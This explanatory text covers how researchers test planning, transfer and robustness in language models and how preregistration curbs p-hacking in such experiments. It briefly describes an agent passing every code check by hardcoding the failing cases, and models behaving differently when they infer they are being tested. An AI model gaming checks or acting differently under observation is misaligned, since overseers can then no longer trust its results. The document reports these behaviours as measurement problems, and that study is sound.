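# Testing planning, transfer and robustness to distribution shift in language models

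## What these experiments study, and how a claim becomes a test

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and usually train it further to follow instructions. People now use these models to write software, answer medical questions and run other programs. They also claim that the models can plan, carry a skill from one task to another, cope when their inputs change, and keep track of what someone else believes. Experiments can test these claims if the experimenter first defines what each one means.

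Planning is the search for a plan, a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting state to a goal. If a lobby opens onto rooms 1 and 2, room 2 leads to room 4, and the money is in room 4, then "enter room 2, enter room 4" is a plan. Transfer occurs when what a model learned on one task improves or preserves its performance on another. For example, a model trained on block-stacking puzzles might get better at loading lorries.

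Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained or first tested on and the data it is now given. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives the example of models trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. They predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but their performance collapsed when researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours.

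Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict behaviour from them. The classic test is a false-belief task, a story in which a character holds a belief that the reader knows to be wrong. In one example, Maxi leaves chocolate in the blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to the green one while he is out. The reader then has to predict where Maxi will look for it.

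### The model as an object of experiment

An experiment starts with a prompt, the text that the experimenter sends to the model. The model computes a score z_i for every token i in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the procedure until the answer is complete. The experimenter can often set one parameter of the draw, the temperature T:

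p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens with scores 2 and 1. It picks the first with probability 0.73 at T = 1 and 0.88 at T = 0.5, and this probability approaches 1 as T approaches 0. Any single answer is therefore one sample from a distribution, and the same prompt may produce a different answer on the next run.

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. A model that has to answer at once can do only a limited amount of computation, and each token it writes first lets it do more. Reasoning models are language models trained further to make use of this, typically by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and other fields where a program can check the result. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) point out in *Anthropocentric bias in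 language model evaluation* that the same model can go from failing a problem to solving it merely because the experimenter allowed a longer trace. A description of the experiment should therefore include the limit on the trace as well as the prompt.

The tests an experimenter can run also depend on access to the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. When a developer publishes them (open weights), an experimenter can keep one exact version and inspect its activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing a prompt. When the developer keeps them private (closed weights), the experimenter sends prompts to a company's server and sees only the output. Many products also wrap the model in a harness, code that builds prompts, stores notes and calls other programs. If the harness includes a route finder, a correct route is no evidence that the model can plan on its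 own.

### Machine behaviour

*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) proposed a field of the same name that would study AI systems through observation and experiment, roughly as scientists study animals or people. It would treat intelligent machines as "a class of actors with particular behavioural patterns and ecology". The proposal was partly motivated by a practical problem. Companies keep code and training data secret, so outsiders can often observe only inputs and outputs, and even the full source code may not be enough to predict what a trained system will do. The paper also noted that the people who study AI systems are mostly the people who build them, and that builders rarely have formal training in experimental method. Builders want a higher score on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, and the methods that help them get one are not necessarily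 good for finding out how a system behaves.

The ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen posed four questions about any behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, what function it serves, and how it evolved. For a model that finds its way through a maze, the mechanism is some computation inside the model, and the development is the training that produced that computation. A behavioural experiment gives only indirect evidence about the mechanism. It can show that the model's answers still fit the map after the map changes, which rules out some mechanisms but not others.

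The 2019 paper covered trading algorithms, driverless cars and dating sites, and it predates the modern chatbot. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025), a framework paper that grew out of a workshop and whose current draft dates from November 2026, adapts the programme to language models by listing what makes them hard to study. Because outputs are random, a researcher should report the number of draws, the temperature and the full spread of responses. Wording affects the answers, as it does with people, but a researcher can try far more wordings on a model and should report how much the results vary. A company can alter or retire a closed model between tests, so the paper recommends recording model identifiers and dates, repeating a fixed set of tests over time, and replicating results on open-weight models. One model can also take on several personas with different tendencies.

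The last two problems on the list are familiar from human psychology. Models may behave differently when they infer that they are being tested, and their training data may include the literature the test comes from. A severe form of the second problem is contamination, where the training data contains the test items themselves or close copies of them.

### From a score to an ability

Most of the interesting claims concern what a model is able to do rather than what it does, and a score alone is not enough to establish them, because two systems can earn the same score in different ways. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, describe two agents that repair faulty code and pass every check. One finds the underlying error, while the other hardcodes the cases on which the code had failed.

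Formally, they let π_A and π_B be two systems, M the score, and φ the property of interest, such as the strategy a system uses. If M(π_A) = M(π_B) while φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B), the score does not identify the property, and the experimenter needs a further measurement of behaviour, B, for which B(π_A) ≠ B(π_B). Read strictly, their definition requires B to separate every pair of systems that differ in φ, which seems unlikely to be possible in any one experiment. In practice, an experimenter names the strategies that would invalidate the conclusion and looks for a measurement that separates those.

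Psychologists have long discussed this problem as one of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of language-model benchmarks. They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 445 that introduced a benchmark. A team of 29 experts coded each paper for the phenomenon being measured, the task used to measure it, the metric, and the authors' claim. About 78% of the papers defined their phenomenon, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just over half (53.4%) presented evidence of validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

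The coding was somewhat noisy. On the 46 papers that the team reviewed twice, agreement between reviewers was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Still, 16% is so low that these limitations don't change the overall conclusion.

One of their examples is benchmarks that reuse questions from mathematics exams that forbid calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score may be good evidence about performance on exam questions but is poor evidence about problems with larger numbers. Validity depends on the claim somebody draws from a test, so the same test can support a narrow claim but not a broad one.

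Linguistics also distinguishes performance from competence. As Millière and Rathkopf define the terms for experiments, performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A nervous student who knows the material may fail an exam, while a student who cheats can do well without competence. Contamination can likewise let a model perform well without competence.

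Like nerves in a person taking a test, some influences on a model's score are not part of the ability under test. Millière and Rathkopf call these auxiliary factors. They cite an experiment by Hu and Frank on sentence pairs such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". Models often did worse when asked which sentence was better English than when the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to each. Answering a question about grammar added a difficulty beyond knowing the grammar. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives a similar account of models' trouble counting the letters in "strawberry". The model receives the word as a few chunks, with no direct access to the letters, so a miscount looks more like a limit of perception than one of reasoning.

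*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) found that models of the time did better on linguistic tests when researchers read the answer from the models' activations than when the models had to perform a task. Instruction training raised performance but left the internal measure largely unchanged. This is suggestive, but van Duijn and colleagues give two reasons for caution: the program that reads the activations may have learned the task itself, and a model may contain information that it never uses. Changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes too gives stronger evidence, but this requires access to the weights and remains rare.

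Callegari and Simonsen (2026), in *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, object to inferring competence from test results. Linguists designed their traditional tests to probe human competence. Language models acquire language by other means, so a model can give the same answers as a human speaker without having the same competence, much as an aeroplane flies without doing what a bird does. Callegari and Simonsen accept tests that measure performance, as long as nobody treats them as tests of human-style competence.

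That concession already covers much of what an engineer needs. "This model finds the shortest route in 90% of mazes with up to ten rooms" is a claim about performance, and it can be true whether or not models resemble people. Millière and Rathkopf would want to go further and ask whether the model is competent. On their definition, a model that had learned a general method of addition would be competent at addition even if no human adds that way, but a model that looked up memorised sums in a table would not be.

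The disagreement is partly about what "competence" means. If it means what people have, Callegari and Simonsen are right almost by definition. If it means a general capacity, the question is empirical, and the evidence is how far success extends to problems that no set of memorised answers could cover. The second sense seems more useful for planning, since a plan either reaches the goal or does not, whoever made it. The objection is stronger for theory of mind, where psychologists wrote the standard stories to test children.

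### From claim to test

The claim that a model can plan routes is too vague to test. A testable version is that, given a written description of rooms and doors it has not seen before, the model uses the description to work out which route leads to the most money.

The experimenter then needs a rival explanation, a simpler way the model could get the same answers. *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) includes a maze that starts in a lobby. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then room 5, which holds 10 dollars. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then room 6, which holds 50. The right choice is room 2, but a model could also choose it by repeating whichever route the text had linked to the larger sum, ignoring the doors between rooms. Because both methods give room 2, a correct answer can't show which one the model used,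 however often the model repeats it.

To separate them, the experimenter manipulates one variable, the doors. Room 3 now leads to room 6, and room 4 to room 5. The money has not moved, but the right choice is now room 1, and a model that repeats the old route will still choose room 2. A model that switches its answer whenever the text announces a change would also pass, so the test needs a control condition, a version that matches the manipulated one except in the feature that matters. Here, rooms 1 and 3 could both lead to an empty room 7, which changes the doors but not the best route.

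| How the model chooses | Original maze | Doors swapped | Harmless change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the route | Room 2 | Room 1 | Room 2 |
| Repeats the earlier best route | Room 2 | Room 2 | Room 2 |
| Switches after any change | Room 2 | Room 1 | Room 1 |

Only the first row is right throughout. One maze is not enough, because guessing between two doors is right half the time and some models may favour the number 1. The experimenter therefore writes many items (individual test questions or problem instances), varies the names, the order and which side the money is on, and treats the items as a sample of the mazes that the claim covers. The outcome could be the share of mazes for which the model gets all three versions right. With random guessing, the expected share is one in eight. For longer plans, researchers often write the problems in PDDL, the standard formal notation for planning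 problems, and check the plans with a validator, a program that executes each plan step by step.

The last step is to state which result would count against the claim. If the model does well on the original mazes but keeps choosing the old route after the doors change, the rival explanation is the better one. The experimenter should write this criterion down before collecting any data, ideally in a preregistration (a public, time-stamped commitment to hypotheses, methods and analysis).

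Researchers need to consider rival explanations for failures as well as successes. Millière and Rathkopf recount a dispute over letter puzzles of the form "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Webb and colleagues found that models matched or beat the average person. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, saw performance fall, and concluded that the models lacked a general capacity for analogy. Webb and colleagues answered that the shuffled version forces a model to count positions in a list, which models of the time did badly without a tool. Both explanations fit the drop in score, so only a further condition, such as one that does the counting for the model, could decide between them. The equivalent precaution in the maze test is to ask the model separately which door leads where.

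### CogEval, an early protocol

Momennejad and colleagues proposed CogEval, a protocol for testing any cognitive ability in a language model. The researcher names the ability, tests it with several tasks that have an established record of measuring it, collects repeated responses, and varies the conditions to control for other influences. They applied the protocol to planning and cognitive maps. A cognitive map is a representation of how places or things connect, like the one that lets a rat find a reward by a path it has not been taught.

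They adapted their tasks from experiments in which people watched videos or sequences of images. Those experiments had never existed as text, so the risk of contamination was low. The tasks used six graphs (networks of points and links), from a simple line to dense clusters, and three domains, so the points could be rooms in one version and people who knew each other in another. There were 15 conditions, including changed rewards, changed doors, shortcuts and detours. They tested temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 because randomness might spoil a plan or help a model out of a dead end. They collected 30 responses per prompt and temperature from each of the three OpenAI models, but one from each of the others, to which they did not have the same access.

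The analysis was a logistic regression, which models the probability p of success through its log-odds:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β_0 + β_model + β_graph + β_domain + β_condition + β_temperature + interactions

Adding the factors one at a time shows how much each improves the fit, measured by a chi-squared statistic. The graph improved the fit most (3,431.5), followed by the choice of model (2,357.9) and the condition (2,080.0). Domain mattered less, and temperature made no detectable difference (1.28, p = 0.53). If a model had a general method for finding routes, its performance should not depend so heavily on the layout of the network, so this result is stronger evidence against the claim than any single low score.

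Average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell as the required path grew longer. The last column covers paths of any length up to the longest shortest path between any two nodes in the graph.

| Model | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | n steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| davinci-003 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Claude 1 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
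| Cohere | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Bard | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

The paper names these eight models, but its results also include a ninth, Pythia-20B. Its text and table also give different sizes for the domain effect (304 and 459), so anyone replicating the analysis should start from the published prompts.

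The errors are more informative than the averages. In graphs with dense clusters, models invented links, took needlessly long routes or went round in loops. Over 20% of GPT-4's four-step plans contained an invented link. When asked for the shortest path to a point one cluster away, GPT-4 succeeded in none of 30 runs at temperature 0 and in at most 10% at higher temperatures. The models could list the links correctly when asked, so misreading the graph is unlikely to explain the failures. Size alone did not explain them either, since models did worse on a 7-point tree than on a 12-point graph of two parallel lines. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that the models succeeded where the prompt had already spelled out whole routes, and had no ready-made ability to plan.

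This is convincing as a conclusion about performance under those prompts but weaker as one about competence, because some of the paper's own scores were much higher with a different prompt. On one kind of shortcut problem, GPT-4 scored 0.56 with the plain prompt and 1.00 when the prompt also asked for a chain of thought, and GPT-3.5 went from 0.52 to 1.00. If the two conditions covered comparable graphs, part of the failure came from having to answer without writing out intermediate steps. But the same addition did not help GPT-4 on shortcuts by teleportation (0.54 without it, 0.50 with it), and in a supplementary experiment GPT-4 still struggled with unfamiliar multi-step paths when the prompt included instructions for a systematic search. None of the eight models was a reasoning model. Reasoning models, which routinely write long traces, appeared the following year, so the 2023 scores do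 not show what current models can plan.

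## Preregistration: what is fixed before a model is tested

In a preregistration, a researcher settles everything that can be decided before collecting data, such as the criterion for failure in the maze test. Medical researchers have long had to register clinical trials. Psychologists and economists took up the practice after large replication projects gave poor results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results but only 36% of the replications did, and the replicated effects were about half as large.

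Critics put much of the blame on researcher degrees of freedom, the defensible choices that a researcher can vary until a result appears. The arithmetic is simple. By convention, a result is significant if data at least this extreme would turn up less than 5% of the time when no effect exists. A researcher who tries k independent versions of an experiment on a non-existent effect therefore gets at least one significant result with probability

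1 − 0.95^k

which is 23% for five versions and 64% for twenty. Rewordings of one prompt are not independent, so the real figures are usually lower, but they still rise with every attempt.

This can happen even when the experimenter is honest. Suppose a model does badly on the mazes, and the experimenter decides that the prompt was unclear and rewrites it. If the model had done well, they would have kept the first prompt. A reader who sees only the final prompt can't tell that the decision to rewrite it depended on the result.

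### Why cheap reruns make it worse

Vaccaro's explanation combines the cost of another attempt with the number of defensible choices. Experiments on people leave many choices open, but recruiting and paying participants limits how many of those choices a researcher can try. Benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their questions and scoring rule are fixed. In a behavioural experiment on a language model, the researcher writes the prompts and chooses the measure, and another attempt takes seconds and costs pennies.

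Her list of these choices has 31 entries in seven groups:

| Stage | What a researcher can vary after seeing results |
|---|---|
| Choice of model | Family, version, sampling settings, token budget, fine-tuned or base model |
| Surrounding software | Memory, tools, placement of instructions, number and roles of agents, timing and batching of requests |
| Prompt | Wording, worked examples, length of context, retrieved documents, order of instructions |
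| Design | Tasks, items, number of samples per condition |
| Handling of answers | Parsing rules, refusals, validity criteria, retries |
| Analysis | Definition of the outcome, averaging, statistical test, covariates, choice among several metrics, outliers |
| Reporting | Which models and conditions appear, exploratory findings presented as predictions, pilot studies left out |

For planning tests, the token budget is probably the preregistration entry that researchers are most likely to overlook. If a researcher raises it in only one condition, the model has room for a longer reasoning trace there, which can produce a difference between conditions that has nothing to do with the mazes.

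Vaccaro simulated one research question under many specifications to show how far such choices can change a result. The question was whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number seen just before. She crossed nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five estimation questions and two rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 specifications. For each one she computed an index that is 0 when the anchor has no effect and typically 0.3 to 0.6 in people. The index ranged from clearly negative, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0.

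A researcher could therefore report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse, and defend the design in each case. They could also pick one model that shows the effect from each of three families and present the agreement as a robustness check.

The simulation doesn't show how often researchers do this. Some of the spread may also be real, since the nine models could well differ in how strongly anchors affect them, and averaging would hide those differences. But the simulation does show that readers can infer little about the other 2,429 specifications from a single published one.

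### What a registration specifies

Vaccaro offers a template that gives each of these choices a field. The researcher first enters the model's exact identifier ("gpt-4-0125-preview", not "GPT-4") and, if the model runs on a company's server, the interface version and date of access. For open weights, the researcher enters a hash of the file, which is a short code that changes if the file changes, and notes any rounding of the weights to save memory. The next fields cover the temperature and other sampling settings, random seeds, maximum number of tokens, time limit and number of retries.

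The preregistration gives the prompts word for word, including the system message and any worked examples. A registered prompt can still turn out to be bad. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), a study of how models compare quantities, registered a forced choice between two unlabelled options. The model got 50% right and favoured one position. The researchers then labelled the options A and B, added the model's standard chat formatting, left the quantities unchanged, and reported the failure of the registered format as a finding.

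Pilot runs would normally catch such a problem, and the template allows them as long as the researcher discloses how many prompts they tried, on which models, and whether the results shaped the hypotheses. Trying fifteen prompts is allowed, but the researcher may have picked the one that happened to give the expected pattern. The template also asks for a statement that data collection has not begun. The registration for *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) could not include one because the main runs were already under way. It disclosed instead that the researchers had seen one model's overall accuracy on two benchmarks but had not yet broken it down in the way their hypotheses required.

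The fields for parsing and exclusions specify what counts as an answer. For the maze test, they cover whether "the second room" counts as "room 2" and what happens if the model refuses, runs out of tokens or returns nothing. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful omissions in medical answers, shows how such a rule can affect a result. The registered plan excluded empty outputs, but the researchers' analysis gave GPT-5.2's empty outputs a score of 4, on a measure where the hypothesis was only that the median exceeded 0.5. Under the registered rule, which also averaged scores by scenario, five of the six models passed the test and GPT-5.2 did not (p = 0.08), according to the paper's table of deviations. Without the registration, nobody outside the project would have known about the original rule.

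For each confirmatory analysis, meaning a test of a hypothesis fixed in advance, the researcher names the primary outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule. In the maze test, the rule could be that the claim fails if the model gets all three versions right in fewer than half of the mazes. If another language model grades the answers, the researcher also registers its version and prompt. The researcher labels all other analyses exploratory, meaning that they look for patterns in data already seen. For robustness checks, a researcher who plans to test three models lists them beforehand and reports all three results. Three successes are much better evidence when those were the only models tested than when the researcher tried six and left out the other three.

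Some decisions have to wait for data. If the mazes are so hard that the model fails them all (a floor effect), or so easy that it solves them all (a ceiling effect), comparing conditions is uninformative. The template handles this with staged rules. One of its examples adds 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20% and switches to harder items from a reserve set if it is above 90%. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) had no such rule. It registered t-tests and analyses of variance, but switched to rank-based tests once the data showed many responses at the ends of the scale. The change was sensible, and the paper reports that it did not alter the direction of any effect. But one more sentence in the registration ("if the responses are far from normal, use the Wilcoxon test") would have settled the choice before the data were collected.

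The record also has to be somewhere the researcher can't quietly change it. Archives such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) and AsPredicted add their own time stamp. Some 2026 studies use "preregistered" for something weaker. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) uses it for files with a time stamp and a hash in the project's own repository, and plainly describes these as local records. For *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers locked the predictions, pass criteria, prompts and grading scripts in git, a program that records every change to a set of files. They call the result irreversible, which seems too strong because the owner of a git repository can rewrite its history unless someone else holds a copy. Still, locking the grading scripts is more precise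 than describing them in prose, and a researcher can deposit the same files in a public archive in a few minutes.

### Objections

Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration makes sense for experiments on people because those are expensive. When an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they wrote, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be." Vaccaro answers that low cost is the reason to preregister, because cost no longer limits how many specifications researchers can try until one works. She draws a comparison with meta-analyses, which pool published studies. These cost almost nothing to redo, but registries for them are now widely endorsed because the results depend so much on which studies the analyst includes.

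Publishing code does not replace preregistration, even when readers can rerun the experiment cheaply. Vaccaro accepts that code lets others reproduce the result, but it leaves out the prompts and models the researcher tried and abandoned. Relying on reruns also shifts work to reviewers, who have deadlines and would have to pay for the extra runs. Once a company retires a closed model, nobody can rerun the experiment. A sceptic who tries ten new prompts still learns something they could not have learned from a registration, so both practices are useful.

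Another complaint is that any one registered specification is arbitrary. Vaccaro concedes this, and her simulation supports it. An honest researcher who had registered a single anchoring experiment could have obtained almost any of the results in it. She proposes registering a set of models, prompts and settings, together with a rule for combining the results, such as a specification curve, which plots the outcome under every combination.

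Researchers can still explore after registering a study, but they can't present an unexpected result as a prediction. This answers critics' further objection that preregistration would prevent accidental discoveries, which have revealed some of the most interesting model behaviours. If an unexpected result matters, researchers can test it in a second registered study, usually for very little money. Preregistration also doesn't require significance tests, since researchers can instead register an estimate with its interval or a prediction on held-out data.

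The remaining problem is that a researcher can cheat by trying hundreds of prompts in private, registering the one that worked, and running it again as a "confirmation". Vaccaro relies on the disclosure of pilot history and the risk of exposure, and admits that dishonest researchers can always lie. This reply is weaker than her others because participants and payments in a study of people leave traces that others might find, whereas a few hundred calls to a model may leave none outside the researcher's own account. Traditional registration works because the data don't exist yet, but a researcher can generate data from a public model at any time, including just before registering.

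### Registering for the next model

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) restore that condition by using a model that nobody can have tested. (P-hacking is tuning an analysis until the p-value falls below the threshold.) The researcher develops the procedure on current models, with as much trial and error as they like. They then register the complete procedure and define which future models are eligible, wait for the first eligible release, and run the confirmatory analysis on it without changes.

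The hard part is defining which models are eligible. A third party should be able to decide from the registration alone whether a new release qualifies, even though companies keep renaming and discontinuing their model families. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming the families and fixing thresholds such as price or a minimum benchmark score. The registration should also say when to give up on a model and move to the next, for example if more than half of its outputs are invalid.

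Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with a known right answer. In one, a model labels 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI. The reviews predate widely available language models, so they take the true share of AI reviews to be 0%. In the other, the model reads 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and decides on which day the person ate fewer calories. No one had intervened between the two days, and in the full dataset calories were lower on the second day 50% of the time. An unscrupulous researcher would want a high percentage in both tasks, to show that AI reviews are common or that a diet works.

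Thomas and colleagues tested 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and 11 configurations, which varied the prompt, the sampling settings and whether the model saw items one at a time or in batches of ten. Some prompts pushed towards the desired answer. One described the second day as a follow-up, when healthier food might be expected. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if the model classified at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or if the second day came out lower in at least 53% of the pairs.

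Let H(m, c) be 1 if configuration c is a successful hack on model m, and 0 otherwise, and let next(m, c) be the next released model that gives valid output under c. Then

mitigation rate = #{(m, c): H(m, c) = 1 and H(next(m, c), c) = 0} / #{(m, c): H(m, c) = 1 and next(m, c) exists}

This rate is the share of successful hacks that fail on the next model. It was 17 of 23 for the reviews (73.9%, 95% confidence interval 53.5% to 87.5%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (72.7%, 58.2% to 83.7%). It stayed at least 60% when the imagined researcher chose the configuration strategically, and at least 50% when they registered for a single company's models, though some of those groups were very small.

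Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the study on AsPredicted on 25 March 2026, six days before xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20. For a registration on a random day in the period they studied, the median wait for an eligible model was 10.3 days. Of the seven configurations that had succeeded on the previous model, GPT-5.4, six failed on Grok 4.20.

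Waiting for new models would not have been enough without registration. Four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one configuration that crossed a threshold, so a researcher free to search among configurations would have found one.

### How much of the failure to carry over is chance?

The protocol depends on the observation that a configuration which distorts one model often fails to distort the next. The diary results are weak evidence for this. A model that guessed on every pair would reach the threshold, labeling the second day as lower in at least 53 of 100 cases, about 31% of the time. If one guessing model reached it by luck, the next would fall short 69% of the time, which is close to the reported 72.7%. Five of the 44 diary "hacks" came from the plainest prompt, which did not push the model in either direction.

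A fairer test compares configurations that succeeded on one model with configurations that did not. If success reflects something about the configuration, the first group should do better on the next model. Thomas and colleagues publish the result for every model and configuration, so the comparison takes only counting:

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Valid results over the threshold | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |
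| Over it on the next model, after success | 6 of 23 (26%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |
| Over it on the next model, after failure | 16 of 163 (10%) | 31 of 129 (24%) |

In the diary task, configurations that had worked before were barely more likely to work again (27% against 24%), so there was very little manipulation for the protocol to stop. In the review task, a configuration that had worked once was more than twice as likely to work again. Of the 23 successes, 11 came from giving Claude and Gemini models ten reviews at a time, which looks like a real effect of the format. Because some hacks did carry over in this task, the 73.9% that didn't is the more meaningful of the two rates.

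Two of the configurations provide another check on the noise. They used the same prompt at temperature 0 and differed only in top-p, a setting that limits sampling to the most likely tokens. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so top-p should make no difference. Yet for 4 of the 18 models with valid diary results, only one of the two runs crossed 53%.

The paper also tests other thresholds and reports that the mitigation rate stays high unless the threshold is very small. Guessing would produce the same pattern. With a threshold of 50%, a guessing model would fail to repeat a success 46% of the time. With a threshold of 59%, the point where Thomas and colleagues say a one-sided test becomes significant at the 5% level, it would fail about 96% of the time. Only 2 of the 184 diary results reach 59%, too few to estimate anything. Adding items would help much more than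 changing the threshold. With 1,000 pairs, a guessing model would reach 53% only about 3% of the time.

The same caution applies to the registered run. All seven cases involve a single pair of models, so they are not independent confirmations. In the diary task, three of the 11 configurations crossed the threshold on Grok 4.20. At that rate, one or two of the six earlier successes would cross it by luck, and one did.

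None of this invalidates the protocol, because a fresh test on data that nobody has seen removes false results from both manipulation and luck. Changing the model has not been shown, at least for the diaries, to add much over running the same model on new items. The clearest advantage of changing the model is that outsiders can verify it. A researcher could secretly generate many sets of "new" mazes and report the best one, but they can't test a model before its release unless they have early access.

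Thomas and colleagues treat the model as a measuring instrument, and expect any good instrument to give the same reading. But an experimenter who asks whether a particular model can plan or has a theory of mind is studying the model itself. If its successor does better or worse, the first result may have been a fluke, or the two models may differ in ability. The next-model rule therefore suits general claims, such as "language models lose their way in mazes with dense clusters", better than claims about one model, which are tested more directly with new items on the same model.

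### Two registrations in use

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked whether language models can predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objects. They measured 12 models on nine evaluations and divided the test conditions into a development set and a locked test set. They wrote down 13 claims after analysing the development set but before scoring any prediction on the test set. Each claim had a direction, a numerical bound derived from the development results by a fixed rule, and the wording they would use if it failed. They then scored the test set once.

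Nine claims held, one held in part and three did not. One of the failed claims concerned two evaluations on which models seemed to know something specific about themselves. On the development data, a model's predictions fitted its own behaviour better than that of other models, by 0.21 and 0.17. On the test data, the differences were −0.11 and +0.03. Without the locked test set, the development results would have looked like a discovery about where self-knowledge is found. In another case, the estimate was close to zero as predicted, but its interval ran from −0.12 to +0.17 and so could not exclude an advantage larger than the margin of 0.05. Blandfort and Pawar therefore report it as a null result and no longer as evidence of equivalence.

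Writing the fallback text in advance is an easy and useful safeguard, because it removes the temptation to describe a failure more kindly later. The bounds deserve more scrutiny than the tally, because some were easy to meet. For example, the correlation between models' plain self-reports and their behaviour only had to be +0.17 or less. It was +0.03, so the claim would have survived a much worse result. The registration is also a file in the project's own repository, so it has the weakness already described.

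Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, registered four studies of programs that automatically search for a better harness around a fixed model. The second and third show how an exploratory result can lead to a confirmatory test. In the second, two searched harnesses raised a model's test accuracy by 34 points over the registered baseline, to 0.540 and 0.545, but always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.539. The registered hypotheses compared the harnesses only with the baseline, so Xu and Chen reported the comparison with the constant answer as descriptive and made it a registered hypothesis in the third study. In that study, the searched harnesses beat the constant answer on one of the benchmarks.

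They registered the fourth study on the OSF in November 2026 to test whether an unbalanced set of examples drives the search towards the most common answer. They failed to commit the fingerprints of the rendered prompts before the first call of the replication phase, and recorded this as a deviation after they knew the results. They then downgraded every result of the study to descriptive. The omission did not change the numbers, and nothing suggests that anyone changed a prompt, but readers can't check this without fingerprints committed in advance.

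Xu and Chen's work also shows that registering a plan doesn't prevent wrong results caused by bugs in the test code. It began with a harness whose gain had replicated on new data. A later audit found that the code had been sending the model the correct answers as part of the conversation, and the replication had the same fault because it used the same code. When Xu and Chen deliberately introduced faults one at a time, replication through the same pipeline reproduced the distortion in 9 of the 20 cases they could evaluate. A registered plan should therefore include checks of the inputs and a trivial baseline.

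### Registered tests of planning and theory of mind

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, preregistered seven hypotheses about a persuasion game. The player has to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts about them and withholding others. The target is a program that always picks the proposal that best fits its preferences, given what it knows. In the revealed condition, the player can see what the target knows and wants. In the hidden condition, the player has to find this out by asking before deciding which facts to reveal, so success requires several steps in the right order.

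They tested five models but registered hypotheses about only one, OpenAI's o1-preview, to limit the number of tests. Five of the seven hypotheses held. Contrary to the other two, people did no better when they could see the target's mind, and o1-preview in the hidden condition did not significantly beat the 10% success rate set as chance. Failed predictions of a model's ability, like the one about o1-preview, easily go unreported when nobody has written them down in advance.

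The follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), tested similar hypotheses on o3, a stronger reasoning model. The researchers again predicted success in the hidden condition, but o3 won only 6% of about 200 games, against 29% for people. The four other hypotheses held, including that o3 would beat people in the revealed condition, which it did by 65% to 22%. Because the researchers had committed to the opposite prediction, it would be hard to accuse them of designing the hidden condition to make the model fail. The registration doesn't establish why it failed, however. Moore and colleagues mention limits in multi-step planning, limits in memory and the target's artificial manner as alternatives to a missing theory of mind. The result also comes from o3, a model from April 2025 that later systems have long surpassed.

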